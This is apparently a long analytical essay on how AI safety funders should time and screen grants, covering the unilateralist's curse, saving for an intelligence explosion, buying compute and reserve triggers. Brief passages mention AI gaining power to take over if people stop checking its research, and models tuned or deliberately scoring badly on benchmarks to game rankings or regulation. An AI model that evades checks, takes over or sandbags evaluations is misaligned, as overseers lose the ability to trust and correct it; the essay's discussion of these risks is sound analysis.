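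A grant to a weak project can do harm if that project takes the place of a better one. Donors paid for PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds that pump water while children play on them, and in some African villages these replaced hand pumps that worked better. In AI, the better project often never got started, so this harm is hard to prove.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, is a disputed example. Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, praising its policy ideas but doubting its political skill, and said that other groups could make better use of the scarce money for lobbying. The centre's director thought that funders were instead supporting too little advocacy. By his count, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought funders kept paying for papers while nobody was turning a dozen good ideas into bills.

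He also complained that funders had no written scoring system, which made it hard to tell why they had chosen one project over another. He had a point, whatever the merits of his own organisation, because a funder can't know whether weak work is crowding out better work unless it has said what each project should achieve.

Laws can last long after people start to doubt them. Since 2005, the United States has required fuel companies to use renewable fuel, mostly ethanol made from corn. Researchers led by Tyler Lark estimated in 2022 that carbon emissions from this ethanol were probably at least 24% higher than those from petrol, partly because farmers had ploughed up more land. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, whose own work had found clearly lower emissions from ethanol than from petrol, disputed the estimate. Whoever is right, corn growers and ethanol producers now depend on the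 law and have a strong reason to defend it.

AI laws are too new to provide a clear example, but a licensing system could work the same way. Companies that already had a licence might defend the system because it kept new rivals out. A funder could support only laws that expire unless legislators renew them, though a useful law might then lapse too.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

A project that five funders reject and one accepts still gets funded. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which each member of a group wants to do good but may misjudge the effects, and any member can act without the others. The most optimistic member's estimate determines whether a project happens, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often,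 a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. One team synthesised the virus and published its work, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

Suppose a grant's true value is V, and each funder's estimate is V plus a random error. The chance that a funder wrongly thinks a harmful grant is good is

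p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the chance that the error is less than x. The chance that at least one of N funders makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the grant is worth −1, a funder approves it only when it overestimates the grant's value by more than 1. If funders' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each funder does this 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten, it is 82%.

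This assumes that the funders make independent errors. In practice, AI safety funders read much of the same research and consult many of the same people. If all five made exactly the same error, they would act like a single funder, and the chance would fall back to 16%.

The curse affects funders who ignore what other people's decisions might reveal. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes how a rational person would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think acting is a bad idea.

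Suppose grants are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A funder that estimates a grant at +1 should expect it to be worth only about +0.5, because high estimates are partly luck. If the funder learns that four others each independently judged the grant harmful, it should expect about −0.5 instead. But if the other four never read the proposal, their silence isn't evidence against the grant.

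### What the remedies cost

Funders can reduce the curse by sharing their estimates, voting, or requiring a higher estimate before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each funder should require an estimate above 0.54 if there are two funders, and above 1 if there are four. The same method gives about 1.1 for five. The table compares these remedies, again for funders whose errors are independent.

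| Who decides | Harmful grant (−1) funded | Modest grant (+0.5) funded | Good grant (+1) funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 69% | 84% |
| Any of five funders | 58% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Any of five, if its estimate is above 1.1 | 9% | 80% | 95% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 83% | 97% |
| Five funders, using their average estimate | 1% | 87% | 99% |
| All five must agree | nearly 0% | 16% | 42% |

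Giving every funder a veto loses the most value of any remedy, because it blocks 58% of grants worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

Of the approaches in the table, sharing estimates works best, but it takes time, and funders may not be able to discuss a confidential proposal. It also loses much of its value if funders adjust their estimates to match whoever speaks first, so they should write their estimates down before they talk.

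The best remedy also depends on how common harmful grants are. If there is one grant worth −1 for every grant worth +0.5, five funders each acting alone will lose about 0.1 units per pair of grants on average, while a majority vote will gain 0.4. If there are nine grants worth +0.5 for every harmful one, acting alone will gain 3.9 units per ten grants, compared with 3.7 for a majority vote and 3.5 for the higher threshold. Where most unusual proposals are good, strict coordination can block more good than the harm it prevents.

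*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons.

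AI safety might have lost such a vote in 2015, when most people thought the risks were speculative. Funders should therefore save votes and higher thresholds for grants that could do serious harm to others, and leave each other free to back research that might merely fail.

### Screening a grant

A funder should answer four questions in writing before making a grant that might do harm. The right-hand column applies them to the OpenAI grant, using Open Philanthropy's own 2017 account.

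| Question | What to write down | The OpenAI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Can the funder undo it? | Effects that would remain after the money stopped | Public approval, and any staff it helped to attract |
| Who else declined, and why? | Their reasons, and whether they read the proposal | Open Philanthropy consulted AI laboratories and safety groups but published no objections from them |
| What would show harm early? | A specific event and a date for checking | Broad questions, such as whether OpenAI was a positive force |
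| Can payment stop? | Payment dates and conditions | $10 million a year, with informal yearly reviews |

A funder's reason for refusing a grant often matters more than the refusal. Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy partly because money for lobbying was scarce, which is little evidence that the centre would do harm. A refusal based on an expected backlash would be a much more important warning. Someone with no personal stake in a grant should also help screen it. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of a researcher there.

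The early warning should be something the funder could observe. In 2018, with Karnofsky on its board, OpenAI announced it would spend more on people and computing power to make breakthroughs in AI. In 2019, it set up a for-profit company. If Open Philanthropy had named either event as a warning sign in 2017, it would have had a clear moment to reconsider. It might still have continued, because more investment also made the board seat more important.

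Paying in stages helps if harm becomes visible before all the money is paid. Muehlhauser's risky grant is worth 20 units on average. If the funder paid it in three equal parts, and could detect harm in time to stop after the first, the loss in the bad case would be limited to about 33 units. The grant's average value would rise to about 33, which is above the bar of 30. But a new organisation that isn't sure of next year's money will find it harder to hire good people, so a funder shouldn't impose stages on grants that carry little risk.

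### Which harms waiting reveals

Some harms soon become visible, often because someone else has already funded similar work. For example, a company may move its safety staff to product work, or a campaign may lose all its supporters in one party. When one country passes a licensing law, others can see whether companies leave. A funder that expects evidence like this within a year may have a good reason to wait.

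Other harms may never become clear. A funder might not find out whether AI arrived a few months earlier because of its money, or whether those months mattered. It also can't observe the better project that would have started if a weaker one hadn't taken its place. Nine years after the OpenAI grant, informed people still disagree about whether it did good, so waiting another year in 2017 probably wouldn't have settled the question.

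When waiting won't help, the funder can sometimes remove the part of the grant that may do harm. Open Philanthropy could have paid only for safety research, which is what OpenAI originally asked about. That would have signalled less approval of OpenAI's other work, though it might have freed some of OpenAI's own money for building AI. It would probably also have meant giving up the board seat. If the funder can't change the grant in this way, it should decide using its current estimates.

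Refusing a grant can also do harm. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger of its nuclear weapons falling into the wrong hands. Task force members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013, according to figures that Open Philanthropy cites.

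The senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan, so the foundations can't take all the credit for the result. Still, Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. A funder that had waited a year to be sure of doing no harm might have missed the vote.

A funder should estimate what will happen without its grant as carefully as what could go wrong with it. Critics are more likely to notice a harmful grant than a useful one that nobody made, so grantmakers have an incentive to be too cautious. To check for this, a funder can keep a list of the grants it rejected as too risky and check each year how the ones that others funded turned out. If most of them went well and none did serious harm, the funder is probably rejecting too many.

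## Whether to save most of the money until AI does the research

In a conversation dated 30 July 2026 in Forethought's *Follow our research*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion and spend it while AI systems are doing the research. Many funders treat the arrival of AGI as the deadline for spending their money, which MacAskill and Davidson think is a mistake.

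### The argument for waiting

Their case depends on very high investment returns and on money still being useful after AGI arrives. People will still have important decisions to make then, and a funder with money left can try to influence those decisions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything. In that time, governments and companies would have to decide who controls the new systems, how to check them and what to use them for. Cook and Corlouer's model gives no value to money left over after AGI, so it can't account for a funder influencing these decisions.

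MacAskill and Davidson also expect AI labour to remove the hiring bottleneck. Funders struggle to spend large sums well today because good researchers and managers are scarce. A research group might need years to grow from 10 people to 1,000. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, the group could start 1,000 copies in a day, provided it had the chips. Returns to extra spending would still diminish, but much more slowly.

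A funder could choose what these AI researchers worked on. Forethought lists biodefence, computer security, research on how AI systems work internally, and neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Companies may leave some of these until last because there is little profit in them.

The next premise is that when thinking becomes cheap, physical things such as laboratories and chips will become expensive in comparison, and institutions may take years to adjust. Suppose the cost of designing a drug falls from $100 million to $1 million. A foundation that noticed at once could pay for a hundred designs for the old price of one, while health ministries were still working from old budgets. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They also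 discuss the danger that only a small elite will get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, so donors who wait could also pay for wider access.

If AGI isn't a deadline, money saved now is more likely to be usable later, which raises s in the test for holding a dollar. Cheap labour and bargains raise v1, the good that a later dollar does. Together with high returns, these changes could easily make holding the better choice.

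But the premises may not all be true at the same time. A post in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, dates the start of an intelligence explosion to when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. At that point, AI would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. People and AI together might achieve about ten times as much as people alone, so a funder would still want to hire people. AI could fully replace them only later in the explosion, when people might have less influence over what happens.

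### Doubts that MacAskill and Davidson raise

MacAskill worries that the whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from the real world one step at a time, which more AI labour can't speed up. Suppose a funder needs five rounds of trial and error to learn how to run a new programme, and each round takes three months of analysis and nine months of watching what happens. Even if AI reduced the analysis to almost nothing, five rounds would take three years and nine months, and the funder would finish only two in an 18-month explosion.

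An AI doing research can try thousands of ways to make a computer program more secure and test each one immediately, but it can't quickly find out whether a new regulator will stand up to the companies it oversees. The argument for saving is therefore stronger for a funder whose later grants would go to mathematics and software than for one who wants to build institutions.

The newsletter post gives one reason to expect more time. AI learns today's research methods from the huge amount people have written about them, but much less material would exist about methods AI had just invented. According to the post, this should slow the explosion but not stop it. A slower explosion would give late funders more time to learn, but they would also wait longer for AI that could replace people.

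Funders' slow decisions could also prevent them from getting the bargains. A funding decision that took the usual three to six months would take up a sixth to a third of an 18-month explosion. A foundation that expects to move faster than governments should check whether it makes decisions quickly now.

MacAskill and Davidson also point out that new money from other donors might crowd out a fund's grants, and that a richer world might offer worse opportunities for philanthropy. Spending too much could distort the field or attract grifters. That risk is a reason for caution today, but it applies at least as much to a plan to spend most of a fortune within a year or two. They also discuss value drift and how donors could bind their future selves.

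They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that small donors can already find enough good projects to fund, so they gain little from being able to spend billions on AI labour later.

### What the percentages mean

Manifund took MacAskill's figure, 5% of a large donor's current budget before the end of 2029, from a draft Forethought had shared with it. Manifund's own figure is 30–50%.

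Forethought doesn't seem to have published the draft. At the end of November 2026, its *William MacAskill* page listed no paper on when to give, and the newest entry was from June. The 5% therefore comes from Manifund's account of unfinished work by MacAskill, with whom it disagrees, and he may since have changed the number.

MacAskill still sees a case for giving some money now. Manifund quotes him as saying that the opportunities visible today are worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. What percentage of a fund this is depends on the fund's size. The table shows the yearly amount each percentage would mean from 2027 to 2029, ignoring growth.

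| Size of fund | 5% in total | 30% in total | 50% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $17M a year | $100M a year | $167M a year |
| $10 billion | $167M a year | $1B a year | $1.7B a year |
| $100 billion | $1.7B a year | $10B a year | $17B a year |

A donor with $1 billion could follow Manifund's advice without giving more than MacAskill's estimate of today's opportunities, as long as other donors didn't fund them first. A donor with $10 billion would have to believe there were several times as many opportunities as MacAskill estimates.

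The last row, $100 billion, is roughly all the money that might eventually go to AI safety. If donors gave only 5% of it by the end of 2029, the field would receive about $1.7 billion a year, almost the same as the $1.6 billion of 2026. If giving kept growing 1.6-fold a year, donors would give about $13 billion from 2027 to 2029, or 13% of the total. Applying MacAskill's figure to the whole field would therefore mean stopping its growth, while applying Manifund's would mean increasing yearly giving at least sixfold.

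Manifund argues that there is room for more spending by pointing out that people will spend $20 billion on the 2026 American election and probably much more in 2028. Better leaders during an intelligence explosion could be extremely valuable. But we can't infer from that total how much good another billion would do in a crowded contest. Private foundations and donor-advised funds can't support candidates, so the example applies only to money that donors haven't yet given to charity. Manifund's other suggestions include $100 million for its own regranting programme, so it has an interest in the answer.

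### What two years of saving must achieve

A worked example shows how useful later money has to be. Suppose a $1 billion fund grows 20% a year and can grant either 5% or 30% of its capital at the start of each of two years. These grant percentages are yearly rates, unlike the totals that MacAskill and Manifund discuss.

| | 5% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at the start of year 1 | $50M | $300M |
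| Granted at the start of year 2 | $57M | $252M |
| Total granted | $107M | $552M |
| Left after two years | $1.30B | $706M |

The slower plan grants $445 million less and keeps $594 million more. If every dollar granted in the two years does the same amount of good, saving is better only if the average dollar kept does more than 445/594, or about 75%, as much good as a dollar granted today. If part of the money kept is spent as usefully as today's grants and the rest does nothing, that part must be more than about 75%.

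The 75% depends heavily on growth.

| Yearly growth | Extra granted by the faster plan | Extra kept by the slower plan | How useful later money must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $413M | $413M | 100% |
| 20% | $445M | $594M | 75% |
| 50% | $494M | $928M | 53% |
| 100% | $575M | $1.65B | 35% |

It also depends on treating every dollar as equally useful. A fund that grants five times as much will have to support weaker projects. If the extra $445 million did only half as much good per dollar as the first $107 million, later money would need to be only about 37% as useful as those first grants. This is one reason a large fund can sensibly save more than a small one.

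### Whether anyone will still be able to influence the outcome

Manifund's most important objection is that people may already have lost influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend. According to Manifund, he suggests that a donor could even let an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its owners intend, run a foundation. Manifund says that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

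Saving the money until an AI can run the foundation is a problem for a fund that exists to make AI safe. By the time the fund can trust an AI with that job, people will have solved much of the problem that the money was for, and handing over the money before then would be dangerous. This objection is weaker for a fund that wants to prevent disease, since it could benefit from trustworthy AI without having to produce it. It is also weaker if people keep control of the foundation and use AI only for research that they can check.

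The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In a passage that a reader quotes below Manifund's post, he calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and says that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well. He thinks money will do much less good later. By then, people will probably either be dead or have collectively lost, or things will be going well, funding will be plentiful, and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He accepts that donors can hedge against different futures, but adds that investing in AI may speed up the danger.

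Mowshowitz barely allows for the case that matters most to MacAskill, in which the explosion has begun but its outcome is still undecided. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people have already lost and money does no good, a 40% chance that all is going well and a dollar does a tenth as much good as it does today, and a 30% chance that the outcome is undecided. For later money to be 75% as useful as today's on average, a dollar in the undecided case would have to do about 2.4 times as much good as one granted now.

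That isn't absurd if the dollar can buy the work of excellent AI researchers at a critical moment. If the fund doubled every year, a dollar spent in the undecided case would need to do only about as much good as a dollar spent today. For someone who gives that case a 10% chance, a dollar spent then would need to do about seven times as much good as one spent today, or about three times if the fund doubled every year.

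Part of the disagreement is about what donors should try to achieve. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks MacAskill is less focused on survival because he expects futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in quality. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, but the average future in which it survives is 10% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival to 81% would add 0.1% of the best future's value. Raising the average quality from 10% to 11% would add 0.8%, eight times as much.

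Waiting makes more sense for a donor who holds this view, because it may be much clearer during the explosion how to improve the long-term future. But the example doesn't show which one-point improvement would cost less. To justify waiting, a donor who cares most about quality also has to think that people will still be choosing the future when the money arrives, so Manifund's objection applies here too.

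On either view, some preparations can't wait. One reader of Manifund's post gave the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The reader thinks the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to AGI, so this work must be well advanced by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to later AI systems, and they suggest preparations to make now. A very large fund could still save most of its money, but only if it pays for the urgent preparations first.

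### What late money could buy

The most obvious thing to buy late is computing power for AI safety research. A funder could use it to run AI researchers, train models for experiments, or monitor other AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Estimates of how much money this could absorb differ greatly. One AI safety writer guessed that today's safety research could use about $100 million of computing power a year. Researchers outside AI companies told that writer they weren't very short of computing power, while those inside said they got a lot of value from having huge amounts of it. The writer who made the 400-fold estimate for a well-invested fund thought that late purchases could absorb tens of billions of dollars at today's value, and would tentatively spend most of the field's money on them. The larger figure depends on AI agents that can do safety research mostly on their own.

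Even that author's estimates don't support saving every dollar now. $1 million given to AI safety nonprofits today does about 1.5 units of good on the author's scale. The same money, invested and later spent on computing power, does about 0.4, or perhaps 1 if the funder invests unusually well. These figures already include investment growth, so an additional dollar does more good if granted now.

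But nonprofits couldn't keep doing 1.5 units of good per million dollars as their funding grew. One estimate suggests that doubling the field's spending would halve the good done by the next dollar. If so, the field should spend more until the next dollar granted to nonprofits does no more good than a dollar saved for computing power. Starting from $1.6 billion a year, spending would reach that point at about $6 billion a year if later purchases do 0.4 units per million, or $2.4 billion if they do 1. Over three years, donors would give between $7 billion and $18 billion, or 7–18% of $100 billion.

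That range lies between the two sides' percentages, but the author called the estimates very unstable, and they don't account for the time organisations need to grow. They do show how a large donor could think today's grants are excellent and still save most of its money.

### Whether outsiders could get computing power

A donor with a billion dollars may not find much computing power for sale when it is most useful. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool divided among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. An outside safety group that bought from that company would compete with all its other customers for the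 remaining 27% or less.

The price of computing power could rise sharply, because a company has a strong reason to keep its chips if AI researchers can use them to make its next model much better. Suppose the price of an hour of computing power rises tenfold before a funder buys any. If an hour also produces 20 times as much useful research by then, the funder gets twice as much research per dollar as before. If it produces only five times as much, the funder gets half as much per dollar, well below the 75% needed in the worked example.

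Chips alone wouldn't be enough, because a company might keep its best model for internal use. A funder could run an openly released model on rented chips, but its AI researchers would probably be weaker than the company's.

A funder could try to secure access in advance. It might, for example, pay $20 million now for the right to rent, in 2029, $200 million of computing power at today's prices. If prices doubled, the right would save it $200 million in rent. If they fell, the funder would let the right lapse and lose the $20 million. The contract should also include access to the company's best available model. A government might still take control of the chips in an emergency. A company's informal promise is much less reliable than a contract. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, and it disbanded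 the team within a year.

A grant now might also secure more computing power for safety research than a purchase later. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project wants companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research that outsiders can see. Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. A rule that moved one more percentage point of that computing to safety would be worth several billion dollars at this one company, more than the $1.30 billion in the worked example. A campaign for such a rule could fail or backfire, but it needs to happen before the explosion.

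Money spent on computing power also tends to do more good early in the explosion than late. In Gan's model, a regulator moves some of a company's computing power from customers to safety research and uses more of it early, relative to what customers get. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Early research helps more because it reduces all later dangers. The percentages follow from assumed risks in a scenario, so they aren't forecasts, but they do suggest that a donor who saves for the explosion shouldn't wait for AI to become as capable as possible.

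People also have to be able to trust the AI's research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who previously advised Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more in their safety work as it improves. Checking everything the AI produces slows progress, but if people stop checking, they may give the AI the power to take over.

Suppose 200 experts can each check five pieces of AI-produced research a month, or 1,000 in total. A funder that pays for 10,000 pieces a month instead of 1,000 will get no more research that anyone can rely on. In that case, money spent later can do more good only if someone has already found a safe way to check less, or to let AI systems check each other. Research on those methods is a good use of money today, and the more donors plan to spend later, the more valuable it is.

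### Spending now to give better later

Manifund quotes MacAskill as distinguishing three uses of a donor's money: grants the donor would have made anyway, investments that will pay for later grants, and current spending that will let the donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best.

Early spending could pay for grantmakers who know how to use AI, contracts for computing power, or organisations that could grow quickly when AI labour becomes available. In the worked example, the fund that grants 5% a year keeps $1.30 billion. If later money is half as useful as today's, that is worth $650 million of today's grants. If the fund spends an extra $50 million on capacity at the start, it gives up the $72 million that money would have grown to and keeps $1.23 billion. If the new capacity raises the usefulness of later money from 50% to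 60% of today's, the remaining money is worth $737 million of today's grants.

The spending pays for itself if it raises usefulness to 53%. The fund that grants 30% a year would need to reach 56%, because it has less money left to benefit from the improvement. A funder that plans to save more should therefore spend more on preparing to use the savings.

Manifund thinks capacity spending and ordinary grants are much the same. An ordinary grant also gives a new organisation time to decide what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of its staff and outsiders. Donors learn from their grants too, by looking back at what worked. Manifund doubts that people can go quickly from giving small amounts to huge ones, though it names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who did.

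If so, the gap between 5% and 30% may be smaller than it looks, depending on what each side counts. A donor who gives 5% to direct work and another 15% to capacity would give 20% in total. Manifund doesn't say whether the 5% in MacAskill's draft includes capacity.

Funders can easily describe any grant as building capacity, so they should name the later spending that each grant will make possible. A $5 million grant to a research group counts as building capacity if the group has a plan for using $100 million of AI labour, including who will check the results. If nobody can describe what the group would do with more money, the funder should judge the grant by this year's work alone.

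A funder can also test the case for saving before committing most of its money to it. It could spend $1 million a year on safety research by the best AI agents it can buy, and have experts blindly grade the results alongside human research that cost the same. The cost of the experts' time should count towards the cost of the AI research. If AI research does less good per dollar than human research in 2027 but more in 2028, the funder will have a much better reason to save for AI labour. If the experts' time still makes AI research too expensive, the funder should pay for better ways to check it before setting aside a billion dollars to buy more.

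## Running a reserve

A funder that holds money should write down what it is holding the money for. Otherwise, whoever runs the fund in 2030 will have to guess which events the donors had in mind, and waiting a little longer will usually be the easiest choice.

A reserve policy divides the fund into immediate grants, money for learning and capacity, and a reserve. For each part, it states what the funder is waiting for before spending the money and when they must reconsider. Here is a policy for a $1 billion fund that starts in January 2027.

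| Part | Amount | What the money waits for | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants now | $250M over two years | A proposal above the bar | Every quarter |
| Learning and capacity | $100M over two years | A question that could change a decision, or a named use for later money | Every year |
| Reserve | $650M | A trigger | 31 December 2028 at the latest |

The ordinary grants total 12.5% of the starting capital each year, within the 8–14% range that the blend of three AI forecasts supported.

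By the end of 2028, the trustees must make a new case for holding the reserve. They should name the grants they expect to make later, re-estimate how much good those grants will do, and explain what has changed since 2027. If they can't agree on a case, a fifth of the reserve moves into the grants budget each year. The fund therefore starts spending the reserve if the trustees do nothing, whereas most funds would keep it invested.

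### What makes a good trigger

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, after which a funder must release or review part of the reserve. "AI becomes dangerous" is a poor trigger because people will disagree about whether it has happened. "An AI system completes a three-week software project in a test run by a named outside organisation" is much better.

A trigger should also be hard to game. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, although the version it released was quite different. A company that does this to impress customers could set off a funder's trigger too early. If high scores later bring stricter regulation, companies may have a reason to score badly instead.

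The warning has to come early enough for the money to be useful. Six months is enough time to buy computing power for an existing team, but not to start a research group that needs 18 months. The policy should therefore state what the released money will buy.

Finally, someone independent should report the event. A research group that would receive the released money has a reason to see an emergency, and an AI company may have a reason to deny one.

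Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

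A funder can allow for this by making release the default. When the trigger fires, the trustees release a first instalment within 14 days unless they publish a reason not to. They can still use their judgement, but they can't avoid the decision by postponing a meeting.

### Testing the candidates

One candidate for a trigger is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR is independent and publishes its results, but its tasks have become too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

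If the time horizon doubles every four months, the range from 5 to 66 hours covers about 15 months of progress. A funder that had set its trigger at 24 hours couldn't tell whether the model had passed it. The results may also come too late. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may not measure a model until some time after its release, or may not measure it at all.

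A funder could use the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, since models still have room to improve on the existing tasks by that measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggested looking at higher success rates after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed many people online by reaching about 16 hours in May. He also noted that the chart covers only software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. If those times were double what they should be, a trigger would fire one doubling too early. That error is much smaller than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem because nobody knows how large an error they cause.

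AI companies' own figures on automated research are closer to what a funder wants to know. Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check them. METR has since studied Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Even so, the study gave a better warning than public information could. Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model was an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 by including models the company hadn't released.

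A funder whose trigger was "AI progress doubles in speed" would have had to decide in November whether METR's finding counted. The central estimate was a speedup of about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam's data on real work at OpenAI suggest otherwise. A policy should therefore specify whose estimate counts, which companies it must cover, and whether the central estimate or the lower end has to pass the threshold.

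METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on companies' internal data. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

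The expenditure horizon could suit a funder that is saving to buy AI research, because it compares the two things the funder might pay for. A reasonable trigger for spending would be a horizon above $100,000 on several different tasks. So far the measure covers only one contest, and the cost of the human work is very uncertain.

Forecast medians are easy to observe, but they make poor triggers by themselves. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as a weak signal because the forecasters have no track record on AGI. A funder who relies on the medians can also count the same evidence twice. For example, the AI Futures Project's latest dates draw on METR's study of Anthropic, which a funder may already have taken into account.

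Laws and elections are the easiest events to observe and the hardest to fake. Waiting until a law passes is usually too late for a funder that wants to shape it, but the publication of a first draft could be a good trigger. For the EU's AI Act, more than two and a half years passed between the Commission's proposal and the deal on general-purpose models. Election dates are known years ahead, so the funder should schedule a review for at least a year before the vote.

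### When the alarm is probably wrong

The fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model was never wrong, but a real trigger will sometimes fire by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the critical period will begin in the coming year, and that the trigger has an 80% chance of firing if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

Out of 1,000 such years, the critical period begins in 100, and the trigger fires in 80 of them. It also fires in 90 of the other 900. It is therefore right in 80 cases out of 170, or 47%. The general formula is

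P = (b × d)/(b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where P is the chance that an alarm is right, b is the chance of the event before the alarm, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps d at 80%.

| Chance before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | 77% |

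An alarm that is right 47% of the time should change what the funder does, since the chance was only 10% before the alarm, but it is a poor reason to empty the reserve. The figures below assume that the good done rises with the square root of the amount spent, and that money helps only if the funder spends it in the right period. They are averages for a $650 million reserve, in arbitrary units.

| Released after the alarm | Average good done |
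|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 |
| Half | 18.0 |
| Everything | 12.0 |

Releasing half is much better than either extreme. The best share to release, x, satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (P/(1 − P))^(1/η)

where η measures diminishing returns. For an alarm that is right 47% of the time, x is 44% if η is 0.5, 47% if η is 1, and 49% if η is 2. A small fund that can't exhaust the good opportunities in either period has no such reason to divide its money, and should choose whichever option does more good on average.

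An independent check is often more useful than a better trigger. Suppose a second test also has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If it confirms the alarm, the chance that the critical period has begun rises from 47% to 88%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 16%. If both tests rely on the same study, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays at about 47%.

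Nobody knows the real detection and false-alarm rates of these triggers. A funder can get a rough idea by applying a proposed trigger to the past few years and counting how often it would have fired. Even then, it may be unclear which alarms were false. Marcus called the reaction to Mythos in May a panic, but six months later METR's study found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

With a 10% annual false-alarm rate, there is a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in five quiet years. The funder should plan for one and not abandon the policy when it happens.

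### Being able to spend within weeks

An alarm isn't much use to a funder that needs six months to approve a grant. Suppose the funder with the $1 billion policy wants to grant $200 million in the first three months after an alarm. It should keep that amount in cash and short-term government bonds, because share prices could fall sharply when the alarm fires. If cash earns 3 percentage points less than shares, holding the $200 million this way costs about $6 million a year. The other $450 million can be in listed shares that the funder could sell within days.

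The funder also needs to know who would receive the money. It could ask 40 existing grantees what each would do with another $5 million, including whom it would hire or what computing power it would buy, and how quickly. The funder would then draft a grant agreement for each one and screen it for possible harm, all before any emergency.

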